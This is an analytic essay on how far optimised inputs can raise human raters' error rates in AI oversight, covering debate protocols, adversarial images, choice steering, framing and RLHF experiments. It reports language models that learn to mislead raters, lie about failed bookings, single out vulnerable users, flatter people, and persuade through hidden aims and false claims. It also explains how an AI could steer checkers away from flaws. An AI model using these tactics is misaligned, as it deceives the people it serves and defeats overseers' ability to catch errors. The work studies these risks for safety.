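Random errors are far less dangerous than errors someone can place deliberately. If 20% of verdicts were wrong at random, a majority vote over 99 verdicts would be wrong less than 1% of the time, and the next level of the argument would remove almost all of those mistakes. So the tolerable error rate depends heavily on how many levels the argument has and on whether anyone can choose which verdicts are wrong.

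Efforts to save human time can further reduce the tolerance for wrong verdicts. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures a debate by the fewest queries that let the verifier always reach the right answer. A company that needs only a few verdicts can take more care over each, but each wrong one then does more damage.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses a similar condition to remove the need for a second debater. It calls a computation ε-robust if changing up to an ε-fraction of the human answers never changes the output. An AI can then report all the answers, and a verifier can check a random sample by asking the human. If more than 1% of the reported answers were false, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This check catches an AI that misreports what people would say, but it doesn't detect people's own mistakes. The ε-fraction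 is a share of the answers used in the computation, so the relevant error rate is the one on questions the AI has led people to.

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement because human judgement is unreliable. They suggest achieving it through redundancy, by rephrasing a question or taking a majority vote of several people. Rephrasing, like Christiano's randomly varied questions, would help mainly with errors that depend on exact wording.

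*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a related argument by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), who warned that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win and proposed diverse juries as a partial remedy. A jury helps to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues note that their jury tests used fixed claims, so they measure average-case reliability and not how juries would handle claims chosen to exploit them.

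### When the person doing the checking can err

These formal models of debate treat human answers as correct by definition. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead analyses a person who checks an AI's claim, possibly badly. The person makes a series of small checks, such as comparing one entry in a conference schedule with the room records. They reject the claim if any check fails and accept it after enough checks pass.

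The guarantee depends on two figures that someone must supply for each round: how often a check would pass a false claim, and how often the person carries it out wrongly. Suppose that, with human mistakes included, a false claim passes each check at most 50% of the time and a true one at least 98% of the time. A claim that must pass five checks then has at most a 3% chance of acceptance if it is false and at least a 90% chance if it is true. With ten checks, these figures are 0.1% and 82%. More checks lower the chance of accepting a false claim, but each one gives the person another opportunity to reject a true one.

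These bounds must hold after every possible conversation, because the AI's answers can influence what the person asks next. If an AI could steer the person towards checks that a false claim passes 95% of the time, the claim would pass all ten of ten such checks 60% of the time. Choosing the checks at random prevents the AI from steering the person away from a flaw, but does not ensure that the person will recognise the flaw when they see it. The procedure therefore still depends on an assumption about the person's worst-case reliability on each small check.

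### Dividing a question so that nobody sees it whole

In 2016, Christiano described meta-execution, an attempt to make people harder to mislead. One person handles a question such as "does conclusion [x] follow from premises [a] and [b]?", where each bracket stands for a part that other people hold and can answer questions about. They break those parts down in the same way. What each person sees depends on both the original text and how the group describes it, which the group can vary at random. An attacker who controls the text must therefore find something that still misleads people after the group has processed it.

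The scheme deals most easily with problems caused by exact wording. If a certain phrase made people behave badly, a group could process the text word by word so that nobody read the whole phrase. In the payroll example, one person might establish that a fix deletes entries and another that the company still needs them, without either seeing the fix described as tidying up. But the group would still have to think to ask whether anyone needs the entries.

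Christiano's harder case is an argument so compelling that it convinces people whether or not its conclusion is true. Splitting up its words does not help, because somebody eventually has to judge whether the reasoning is sound. He hoped people could judge it by a more abstract procedure than reading it and consulting their intuition. They could then review a record of their steps, such as "I concluded that x followed from a and b", and ask whether those steps should have convinced them.

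An attacker might construct an argument that passes this review, a review of the review, and so on. Adding rounds would then never make a successful attack harder than finding that one argument. Christiano could not think of a plausible false argument that would pass at every level, and he was unsure whether an argument that people endorse at every level should count as unreasonable. His failure to think of one is some reassurance about arguments that people can invent, but he was worried about arguments from more capable systems.

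Some judgements also can't be divided further. Christiano's example is a person who panics when considering a thought experiment about torture and answers irrationally. An attacker could arrange for the most important step to depend on such a reaction.

Dividing a task adds risk when every step has to be right. If a conclusion depends on 20 steps and people get each one right 99% of the time, they will get all 20 right only 82% of the time. Another researcher later objected that the scheme resembled a bureaucracy whose members behave well but which might not behave well as a whole. Christiano had experimented with meta-execution in a programming project and became more optimistic about it, though he expected it would be hard to tell whether it made people more secure. He later added a note that the basic approach still seemed plausible, but that meta-execution clearly could not work on its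 own.

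## How far optimised images, choices and wordings can move people

All four approaches depend on how much more often people go wrong when someone chooses what they see in order to influence them. Typical error rates are a good enough guide if the increase is small, but if it is large, a designer needs a strict limit on search or a procedure that still works when many verdicts are wrong. The clearest measurements come from vision, because researchers can alter a picture freely and calculate exactly how much it changed. Researchers have also optimised the rewards in simple choice tasks. The evidence is less direct for wording, which matters most in AI oversight.

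### Images

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether the small changes that fool image classifiers also affect people. Researchers had long assumed that they do not. The team searched for changes that would make ten classifiers all mistake, for example, a cat for a dog, reasoning that a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool a brain. The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns, and pressed one of two buttons to say what they had seen.

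As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned each change upside down before adding it to the picture. This kept the amount of visual noise the same but broke the match between the change and the picture. Accuracy was lower with the upright change than with the inverted one for 22 of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 16 of the 24 who judged spiders and snakes, and 23 of the 32 who judged broccoli and cabbage. In another test, the picture belonged to neither category, such as an aeroplane shown among the cats and dogs, and the change favoured one of the two. Participants chose the favoured category significantly more than half the time.

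These effects were modest. The changes fooled two classifiers that had played no part in the search 57–89% of the time, while people with no time limit generally saw the pictures correctly. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023) found a slight influence under longer viewing too. In one experiment with very small changes, people chose the answer that the change favoured 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and 85.3% for a neural network. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) were more sceptical. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, they found that people's agreement with networks on adversarial images fell to near chance once they controlled for details such as which answers were on offer.

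A better search changed the estimate of the human worst case, which the work above had suggested was close to the average. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used networks adversarially trained on altered images to find changes to photographs of nine kinds of animal. Earlier research had found that such networks internally match the primate visual system more closely than ordinary ones do. Gaziv and colleagues showed the altered photographs to 119 people for 200 milliseconds each and asked which of the nine animals they had seen.

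They measured the size of a change as a distance. Each picture consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, and two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart. Shifting every number by about 0.08 makes a change of size 30. The supplement to the conference version of the paper, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, gives the error rates for random changes of that size.

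| Picture | Answers that differ from the original category |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 11.6% |
| Random change of size 30 | 13.4% |
| Change of size 30 found by an adversarially trained network | about 90% |

The search could also steer people to a chosen category. With changes of size 30, people reported the target category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Blending in part of a real photograph from the target category, up to the same size, had no effect, and neither did changes found by an ordinary network. The method worked nearly as well on photographs from the internet and social media (55%).

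Random changes of length 30 do so little because that length is spread across 150,528 dimensions. Such a change typically moves the picture only about 0.08 in any one direction that matters to a viewer, and the best of a million would move it only about 0.4. An optimised change can move it the full 30 in that direction. Gaziv and colleagues found their changes in at most 2,000 steps per picture, and 100 pictures took under five minutes on one processor. Selecting among random draws would never find these changes, so the earlier limit on the number of candidates gives no protection against a searcher that can calculate which direction to move the picture.

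The search also used no human responses. The network had learned only from labelled photographs, yet it resembled human vision closely enough to stand in for the participants. Even if a developer withholds raters' verdicts from an AI system, the system may already contain a good enough model of the raters to influence them.

### Misled viewers or different pictures

The participants in Gaziv and colleagues' 2023 experiment may not have made mistakes at all. When they saw pictures with changes of size 20 for various times up to 800 milliseconds, longer viewing did not weaken the effect, which suggests that many of the altered pictures really do look like the new animal. Elsayed and colleagues had a stronger case that they had fooled their participants, because their altered pictures looked normal to anyone with enough time.

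*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports similar cases with much smaller pictures. Some changes altered what people saw even though they were within a standard limit that researchers who test classifiers usually assume rules this out. The classifier labelled one altered picture of a house as a road, and an overwhelming majority of human observers also saw a road.

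These viewers were right if the task was to say what the image looks like now, but wrong if it was to say what the camera photographed. Oversight questions are usually of the second kind, because whether a payroll fix deletes needed records does not depend on how the proposal reads. But the definition of worst-case error allows only presentations that leave the right answer unchanged, and some of these edits arguably change more than the presentation. The experiment is stronger evidence about how stable people's judgments are than about whether they are wrong. People who barely react to random changes can react strongly to deliberately chosen changes of the same size, so a test with random changes cannot establish that they are robust.

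### What later work adds

*L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of network to help people classify pictures. The network's scores predicted which pictures people would misclassify, and altering pictures to raise the score for the correct category made animals easier to recognise. Standard image-enhancement tools altered the pictures more and did not help. Novices then learned to identify moths, skin lesions and colon tissue, starting with easy, enhanced pictures. When tested afterwards on unaltered pictures, they beat chance by 33–72% more than a control group did. Optimisation can therefore make human verdicts more accurate when whoever runs it knows the right answer and aims for it.

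Other results show that these models of human vision are still incomplete. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) took four of the best adversarially trained classifiers and, for each of the six pairs, generated pictures that the two classified very differently. People largely agreed with one another about these pictures, but the classifiers mostly matched their answers no more often than chance. This is a hard test, since at most one of two disagreeing classifiers can be right about any picture, but it shows that a network can be robust to small changes and still draw the boundaries between categories in different places than people do.

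That is only mildly reassuring, because a searcher needs a model that leads to some inputs that work, not one that predicts people everywhere. If it can test candidates on a few people, it can discard the failures. Gaziv and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds for the same reason. Changes had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as the networks, and a search using a closer model of human vision might find smaller changes that work.

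### Repeated choices

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced a competition to steer people's choices under fixed rules. A participant chooses between two options 100 times and wins a cent whenever the chosen option has a reward attached on that turn. The participant never learns what the other option would have paid. The designer tries to make the participant favour one option, but must attach exactly 25 rewards to each, so neither is better overall.

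There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to arrange the rewards in advance. A designer working from intuition might put the target option's rewards first and the other option's last. A designer with a mathematical model of how people learn can search for a better arrangement, and an adaptive program can also respond to each choice. Dan and Loewenstein compared these methods on simulated choosers that followed Q-learning, a standard model in which a learner keeps a running estimate of each option's reward.

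Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tried the task on real people. They trained a neural network to imitate 484 people who had done the task without an adversary. They then trained a second network against this imitation, rewarding it each time the imitation chose the target, and tested it against 157 new participants.

The competition's winning program relied instead on its designers' guess that people like regularity. It rewarded the target option in a simple pattern, such as every second choice and later every third, and interrupted the pattern whenever the participant chose a different option. The designers, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), describe the program in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*.

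| Method | Chooser | Target chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitive fixed schedule | Simulated | 55% |
| Optimised fixed schedule | Simulated | 64% |
| Optimised adaptive schedule | Simulated | 70% |
| Schedules optimised for the wrong model | Simulated | 52–53% |
| Adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues | 157 people | 70% |
| Pattern program of Shani-Narkiss and colleagues | 262 people | 69.8% |

With no steering, the expected share is 50%, so both programs that played against people gained about 20 percentage points, although they had little in common. The optimizer's curse could have inflated the winning score, but two nearly identical versions of the program scored 70.4% and 69.2%. Because the two approaches agree, about 70% might be the limit under these rules, but Shani-Narkiss and colleagues think a higher score is possible because they chose several details of their program arbitrarily and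 could probably improve it.

Both programs hid the other option's rewards by placing them on turns when the participant was unlikely to choose it. Participants who tried that option found few rewards, so they had good reason to avoid it. A rater who judges an agent's work from examples the agent selected is in a similar position, and thinking harder about those examples would not correct for the selection.

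The steering also cost participants money. Under the pattern program, those who divided their choices fairly evenly won 28 rewards on average, while the rest won 24.6. Participants varied a good deal in how susceptible they were, and some hardly favoured the target.

An adversary with less control had a smaller effect. In a second experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues, 139 people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could decide only when the rare symbols appeared, and it couldn't see how participants responded. It raised the average number of errors per participant from 9.5 to 11.7 over 350 trials (2.7% to 3.3%). Planning for the average would have been good enough in this case. The result suggests that a restrictive interface with no feedback can keep the search-limited worst case close to the average.

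In their third experiment, the adversary played a partner in an investment game. On each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units and chose how many to invest. The adversary received three times the investment and decided how much to give back. One version, trained to maximise its own earnings, repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and gave back nothing in the last round. Another, trained to equalise the two players' earnings, produced a smaller gap between them than random repayments did. The same method worked for both a harmful goal and a benign one, as it did with pictures.

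### Wordings

No comparable experiment has optimised the description of a risky choice against a model of human readers. Framing researchers have instead varied descriptions to learn which features matter. The spread of their results gives some idea of how much variation a search for the most influential wording could exploit.

In *Accelerating Psychological Science with Metastudies*, DeKay and colleagues divided 2,338 participants among many tiny experiments, each with a different combination of features drawn from a much larger set of possibilities. The framing effect was similar across most of the features they varied, but it was up to twice as large when they replaced the certain option with a slightly risky one. Doubling the average shift of 26 points cited earlier would give 52 points, about the same as in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem.

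Neither main theory predicted this. Prospect theory implies the change should shrink the effect. Fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people choose by the rough gist of each option, implies it should make no difference. A designer could not have used either theory to list the most dangerous presentations in advance, but an AI could find effective ones without a theory by trying many and keeping those that worked.

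A metastudy estimates average effects more reliably than extreme ones. If one of the tiny experiments had 20 people in each frame, the difference between frames would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points. The largest differences would then be mostly due to chance, so finding the strongest combination would require retesting the leading candidates on more people.

DeKay's replication gave 1,697 people, closely matched to the US population, one of 18 combinations of descriptions, nine in each frame. The results confirmed that much of the variation in people's preferences depended on whether the descriptions mentioned good outcomes, bad ones or both. The framing effect can change direction as well as size, depending on how the descriptions match. The finding that framing effects can persist even with complete descriptions is now based on 477 people instead of 97. Requiring full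 disclosure would therefore remove some of the wordings an AI could use, but not all of its influence.

### What the nudge dispute implies about extremes

Framing is one kind of nudge. Nudges influence people by changing how they encounter a choice, without removing options or significantly changing their incentives. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues combined about 200 papers on nudges and reported an average effect of 0.42 standard deviations. Critics thought this far too high. *The real problem of that nudge meta-analysis*, a post on a statistics blog, argues that even careful averaging can't remove publication bias. A reanalysis cited by Shani-Narkiss and colleagues put the corrected average at 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14.

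The original paper had included corrections of its own. If publication bias was severe, the average fell to 0.03, but the estimated variance of true effects between studies, τ², rose from 0.20 to 0.34. An average near zero can therefore conceal large effects. If true effects follow a normal curve, the published figures imply the following:

| Assumed publication bias | Average d | τ² | Share of effects above d = 1 | Expected largest of ten effects |
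|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.20 | 10% | 1.1 |
| Moderate | 0.31 | 0.23 | 8% | 1.0 |
| Severe | 0.03 | 0.34 | 5% | 0.9 |

By the conversion used earlier for framing effects, d = 1 is equivalent to a split of 28% against 72%. The severe correction removes 93% of the average effect but only about a sixth of the expected largest effect among ten nudges. The dispute therefore matters a lot for judging the typical nudge, but much less for judging what a searcher could achieve by picking the best one.

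These calculations show only that a small average does not imply a small maximum. They again assume a normal curve. The variance between studies comes from different subjects, populations and outcomes as well as different nudges, so a company could not expect ten wordings of a single proposal to vary as much. The estimate of τ² also depends on the assumed form of publication bias, and Mertens and colleagues found only partial support for the severe version in their data.

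David Yeager, commenting in the blog post, gives a more concrete reason to believe in large differences. Default options, which take effect unless a person opts out, can have effects of about d = 1, while messages about neighbours' energy use have effects of about d = 0.02. He adds that specialists in a very large trial overestimated the effects of their own nudges roughly tenfold. A searcher that relied on expert opinion might therefore choose badly, and one that learned from actual responses would have an advantage.

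### From quick responses to considered judgement

Most oversight decisions take longer than a glance at a photograph. Elsayed and colleagues' pictures lost most of their effect when people had time to look, and the bias towards the favoured category was significant only in participants' faster answers. Gaziv and colleagues found that longer viewing gave no such protection, but the 800 milliseconds they allowed is still too short for deliberation. Someone with more time who suspected a trick could zoom in, compare the original file or ask a colleague.

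More time can also help an adversary that adapts. Under the pattern program, participants' average preference for the target grew through most of the session, because each choice gave the program more information and each hidden reward made the other option look worse. A long conversation with an AI system likewise gives the system more chances to adjust, though it also gives the rater more chances to notice a problem. The experiments don't show which effect would be larger in a review of real work.

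The stakes were also tiny. Players in the choice tasks received 40 cents plus a cent for each reward, so seeing through the scheme would have earned them only a few cents more. A reviewer who could lose a job over a bad approval would presumably try harder, but effort helps only if the reviewer can get the missing information. The participants could not see the rewards they had missed, whereas a payroll reviewer could open the database and check which records a fix deletes. Independent access to the facts is probably a better reason than motivation to expect real raters to do well.

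Expertise is a weaker reason, since it did not seem to reduce framing effects in the earlier studies of physicians and academics. Talbot and colleagues' training improved novices' accuracy on medical images, but they tested it on ordinary images, so the improvement was in average-case reliability. No researcher in these experiments trained people and then searched for new material that would mislead them.

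Field trials of nudges are the best reason to expect smaller effects outside the laboratory. Yeager notes that effects shrink when an intervention has to influence many decisions over weeks or months. For example, a household may read a message about energy use once and then have to remember it every evening. But a rater decides whether to approve only once, while the AI's presentation is on the screen. In that respect, approval resembles choosing whether to accept a default, where the largest effects occur.

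## What happens when AI systems are trained or selected for human approval

The experiments on pictures and rewards optimised what people saw, but none trained a language model to write for approval. The most direct test for AI oversight is to train a language model on human feedback and have people check its answers before and after training. The experimenter has to know which answers are correct, because approval should also rise if the answers improve, so a rise by itself doesn't show that raters are making more mistakes.

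### Raters' errors before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran this test on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used a model with 7 billion parameters for each task. One answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs to solve algorithm puzzles. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. In the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests of their own.

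Human raters then checked the answers to 250 questions per task. The 35 readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per answer, and the 10 programming students had ten minutes. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
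|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers themselves became hardly any more accurate. If accuracy stays exactly constant, the number of extra mistaken approvals follows from the other figures:

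rise in false approvals = (rise in approval + rise in error) / 2

This gives about 11, 8 and 14 extra false approvals per 100 answers. In programming, nearly all of the rise in approval came from false approvals. In the first reading test, false approvals rose by more than total approvals, so raters must also have rejected about five more correct answers per 100.

The trained models' mistakes were harder to spot. On the reading task, the model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. On the programming task, its code was harder to follow, and its faulty programs often passed every test a rater wrote. The programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness does not explain the result. A few gullible raters do not explain it either, because between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the experiment, did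 worse when judging the trained model's work.

In the first reading test, training pushed the raters' error rate past 50%, the point at which majority votes start to increase errors instead of reducing them. If every question were equally hard and raters erred independently, a majority vote of nine raters would be wrong 33% of the time before training and 70% of the time after it.

### When the model cannot learn the right answer

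Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the model received only the opening of each passage during training. They estimate that 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no part of the passages, so they could score an argument only on how right it sounded.

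Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, a newer model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the part with human raters or retrain the models for the other two tests, but they found that the software had also cut off about 30% of the programming problems.

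*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. The team wrote that common training software also shortens inputs, and that they had hidden the passages from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source. Much real oversight does rely on such raters, but few companies would knowingly ask a model to answer questions about text it can't see.

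The human results remain good evidence of what happens to raters when training rewards persuasion and the model has no way to be right, but they are weak evidence of how often ordinary training creates that situation. Wen and colleagues also trained a model directly on correctness. It became more accurate, and its remaining mistakes misled raters far less often. The invented payroll agent likewise became more honest under training when it could recommend the right fix. An error rate measured before training is therefore most likely to be too low on work that the model can't yet do well.

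### Ratings from users

Companies also train models on ratings from ordinary users, who have no duty to check what they rate. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated this kind of training. One language model played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers repeatedly retrained a safety-trained model using those ratings.

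In one setting, simulated users asked for a booking and could not see that the booking tool had failed. They tended to rate the model lower when it admitted the failure, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through or to talk them out of the trip. In another, users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to give it.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users in this second setting vulnerable. The model learned to recognise them from background details and encouraged them, while it gave the others sensible advice. This behaviour is hard to detect from average error. Even if such a model misled every vulnerable user, the error rate across all users would rise by at most two percentage points, and a random check of 50 conversations would have a 36% chance of including no vulnerable user.

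Adding safety examples to training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes the trained model learned subtler manipulation instead.

El and Zou (2025) found a similar trade-off in *Moloch's Bargain* when they trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. Neither project shows how often real people reward this behaviour.

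Two studies of real people suggest that they sometimes do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. The most common problem was distorted beliefs about reality, and its severe form appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than usual. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers did not reliably discourage such conversations. These findings are observational, and people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't.

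In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants discussed a personal conflict with either a *sycophantic* model, which tells users what they want to hear, or a less flattering one. Those who used the sycophantic model rated its answers as better and trusted it more, but were less willing to repair the conflict. For advice of this kind, a high rating can accompany a worse outcome even before a model is trained on the ratings, and such training would then favour the worse advice.

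### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial separately, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

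User approval also influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

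OpenAI in effect used similar judgements to train the model and to check it. If users like flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them, and a trial based on whether they like the result will show an improvement. The testers were a more independent check because they compared the model with a written standard of behaviour. OpenAI gave no figures for the ratings, so the episode confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect was.

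### Leaderboard votes

A developer can also select for approval without training on it, by making many versions of a model and releasing the one that people prefer. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes, and a high position is good publicity. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a few companies could test several versions there privately and withdraw scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

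In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, customised for human preference, on the public leaderboard, where it ranked near the top. The version that people could download ranked far lower when the site later tested it.

Chance alone can inflate the best of 27 scores. If all 27 versions were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 rating points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. That is a modest gain, equivalent on the usual scale for such ratings to winning 53% of comparisons instead of 50%. The gain from selection can be larger when voters really do like some versions more than others, for example because some are chattier, and collecting more votes doesn't remove those differences.

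Votes are useful for training too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, and that even limited extra data could raise a model's score on a test built from similar questions by up to 112% in relative terms. Some of that gain may be real improvement on the kinds of questions visitors ask, but it makes a score on the site a poor guide to how a model would do with other questions or more careful raters.

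### Choosing the most persuasive reply

Persuasion experiments measure more precisely how selection affects real people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average.

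The team trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. In later conversations, a chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The team also fine-tuned models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
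|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses replies, open models | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, open models | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

Selection made the models more persuasive. For the smallest model tested this way, the effect grew from about 6 points to 9. But the gain was small for the amount of search. Choosing among 12 replies at each of seven turns could make a particular conversation up to 12⁷ (about 36 million) times more likely, which is 25 bits of selection. A limit on error based on 25 bits would be too loose to be useful, yet selection moved average opinion by only 2.3 more points. The gain was about 0.6 points for commercial models, whose replies may have varied less. Tailoring arguments to each person added less than half a point.

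Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence increased persuasion about as much as selection did, adding 2.3 points compared with telling it to be persuasive. It also made some models less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under others.

The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making more claims, not what made the models persuasive. One model that was told to use made-up information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Among models that had received the same further training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, so persuasion and accuracy can also rise together.

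The most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Nearly 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average condition. Changing one's mind about a policy is not necessarily a mistake, so the opinion shifts aren't error rates. But a developer who measured only the average condition would have underestimated the shift from the most persuasive combinations by about 40%.

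### Speed, volume and fading effects

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a separate test, an AI persuaded people to give away 14.7 percentage points more of a £1 bonus than professional fundraisers did.

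The AI systems' advantage depended on volume. They wrote almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A company could apply the same restriction to the proposals its raters read, although a short proposal might leave out something they need.

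Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Asking raters whether they felt misled would therefore be a weak check on accuracy.

Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about lasting changes in public opinion, but less so about oversight, where approvals take effect immediately.

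### Hidden aims and explicit tactics

Political opinions can't be scored as right or wrong, so other researchers have used decisions with a clearly better option. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to talk to one of three AI agents. The neutral agent tried to help. The second had a hidden aim of steering the person towards a harmful option, and the third had the same aim plus established psychological tactics. Participants rated four options, one good and three harmful, before and after the conversation. The scenarios were hypothetical and involved either purchases or emotional problems such as conflicts.

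| Agent | Switched to a harmful option, purchases | Switched to a harmful option, emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and psychological tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure for the neutral agent in purchases, 35.8%, but the difference from the other two agents is still large. The tactics did not increase the rate of harmful choices. They may have made the agent's hidden motive easier to notice, since 29% of participants in the purchase scenarios mentioned signs of one when the agent used the tactics, compared with 13% when it did not. Even so, more than three-quarters of the people who talked to either manipulative agent found it helpful.

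*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test at Google DeepMind, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a policy question, an investment choice or a choice between food supplements. In one condition, it had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, it had only a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive. A comparison group read cards that also favoured one side.

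On public policy, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards. The version with instructions used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies and the version with only a hidden goal in 8.8%, but the two did not differ significantly in how many minds they changed. In the investment task, the instructions made a difference on only one of the four outcomes. In the health task, the version with only a hidden goal was less likely than the cards to strengthen a view people already leaned towards, while the version with instructions reversed more people's preferences than either the cards or the other version. Results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries.

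A monitor that counts manipulative phrases could therefore miss much of the influence an AI has. A company also can't safely assume that an error rate measured in one subject or country applies to another, because people's susceptibility may differ even when the model and its instructions stay the same.

### Projecting a measured error rate

A designer who has measured raters' error rate before optimisation may want a rough estimate of the rate afterwards. A change in odds, the number of wrong verdicts for each right one, is easier to apply to a new starting rate than a change in percentage points, because a 24-point rise from 41% means something different than a 24-point rise from 5%. In the Bradley-Terry model, wording that makes the worse option seem better by a fixed amount multiplies the odds of error by a fixed factor.

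| Evidence | Before or neutral | After or manipulative | Odds multiplied by | What a 5% error rate would become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 2.2 | 10% |
| Wen and colleagues, reading (both rewards) | 41.0% and 46.7% | 65.1% and 70.2% | 2.7 | 12% |
| Sabour and colleagues, purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 4.0 | 17% |
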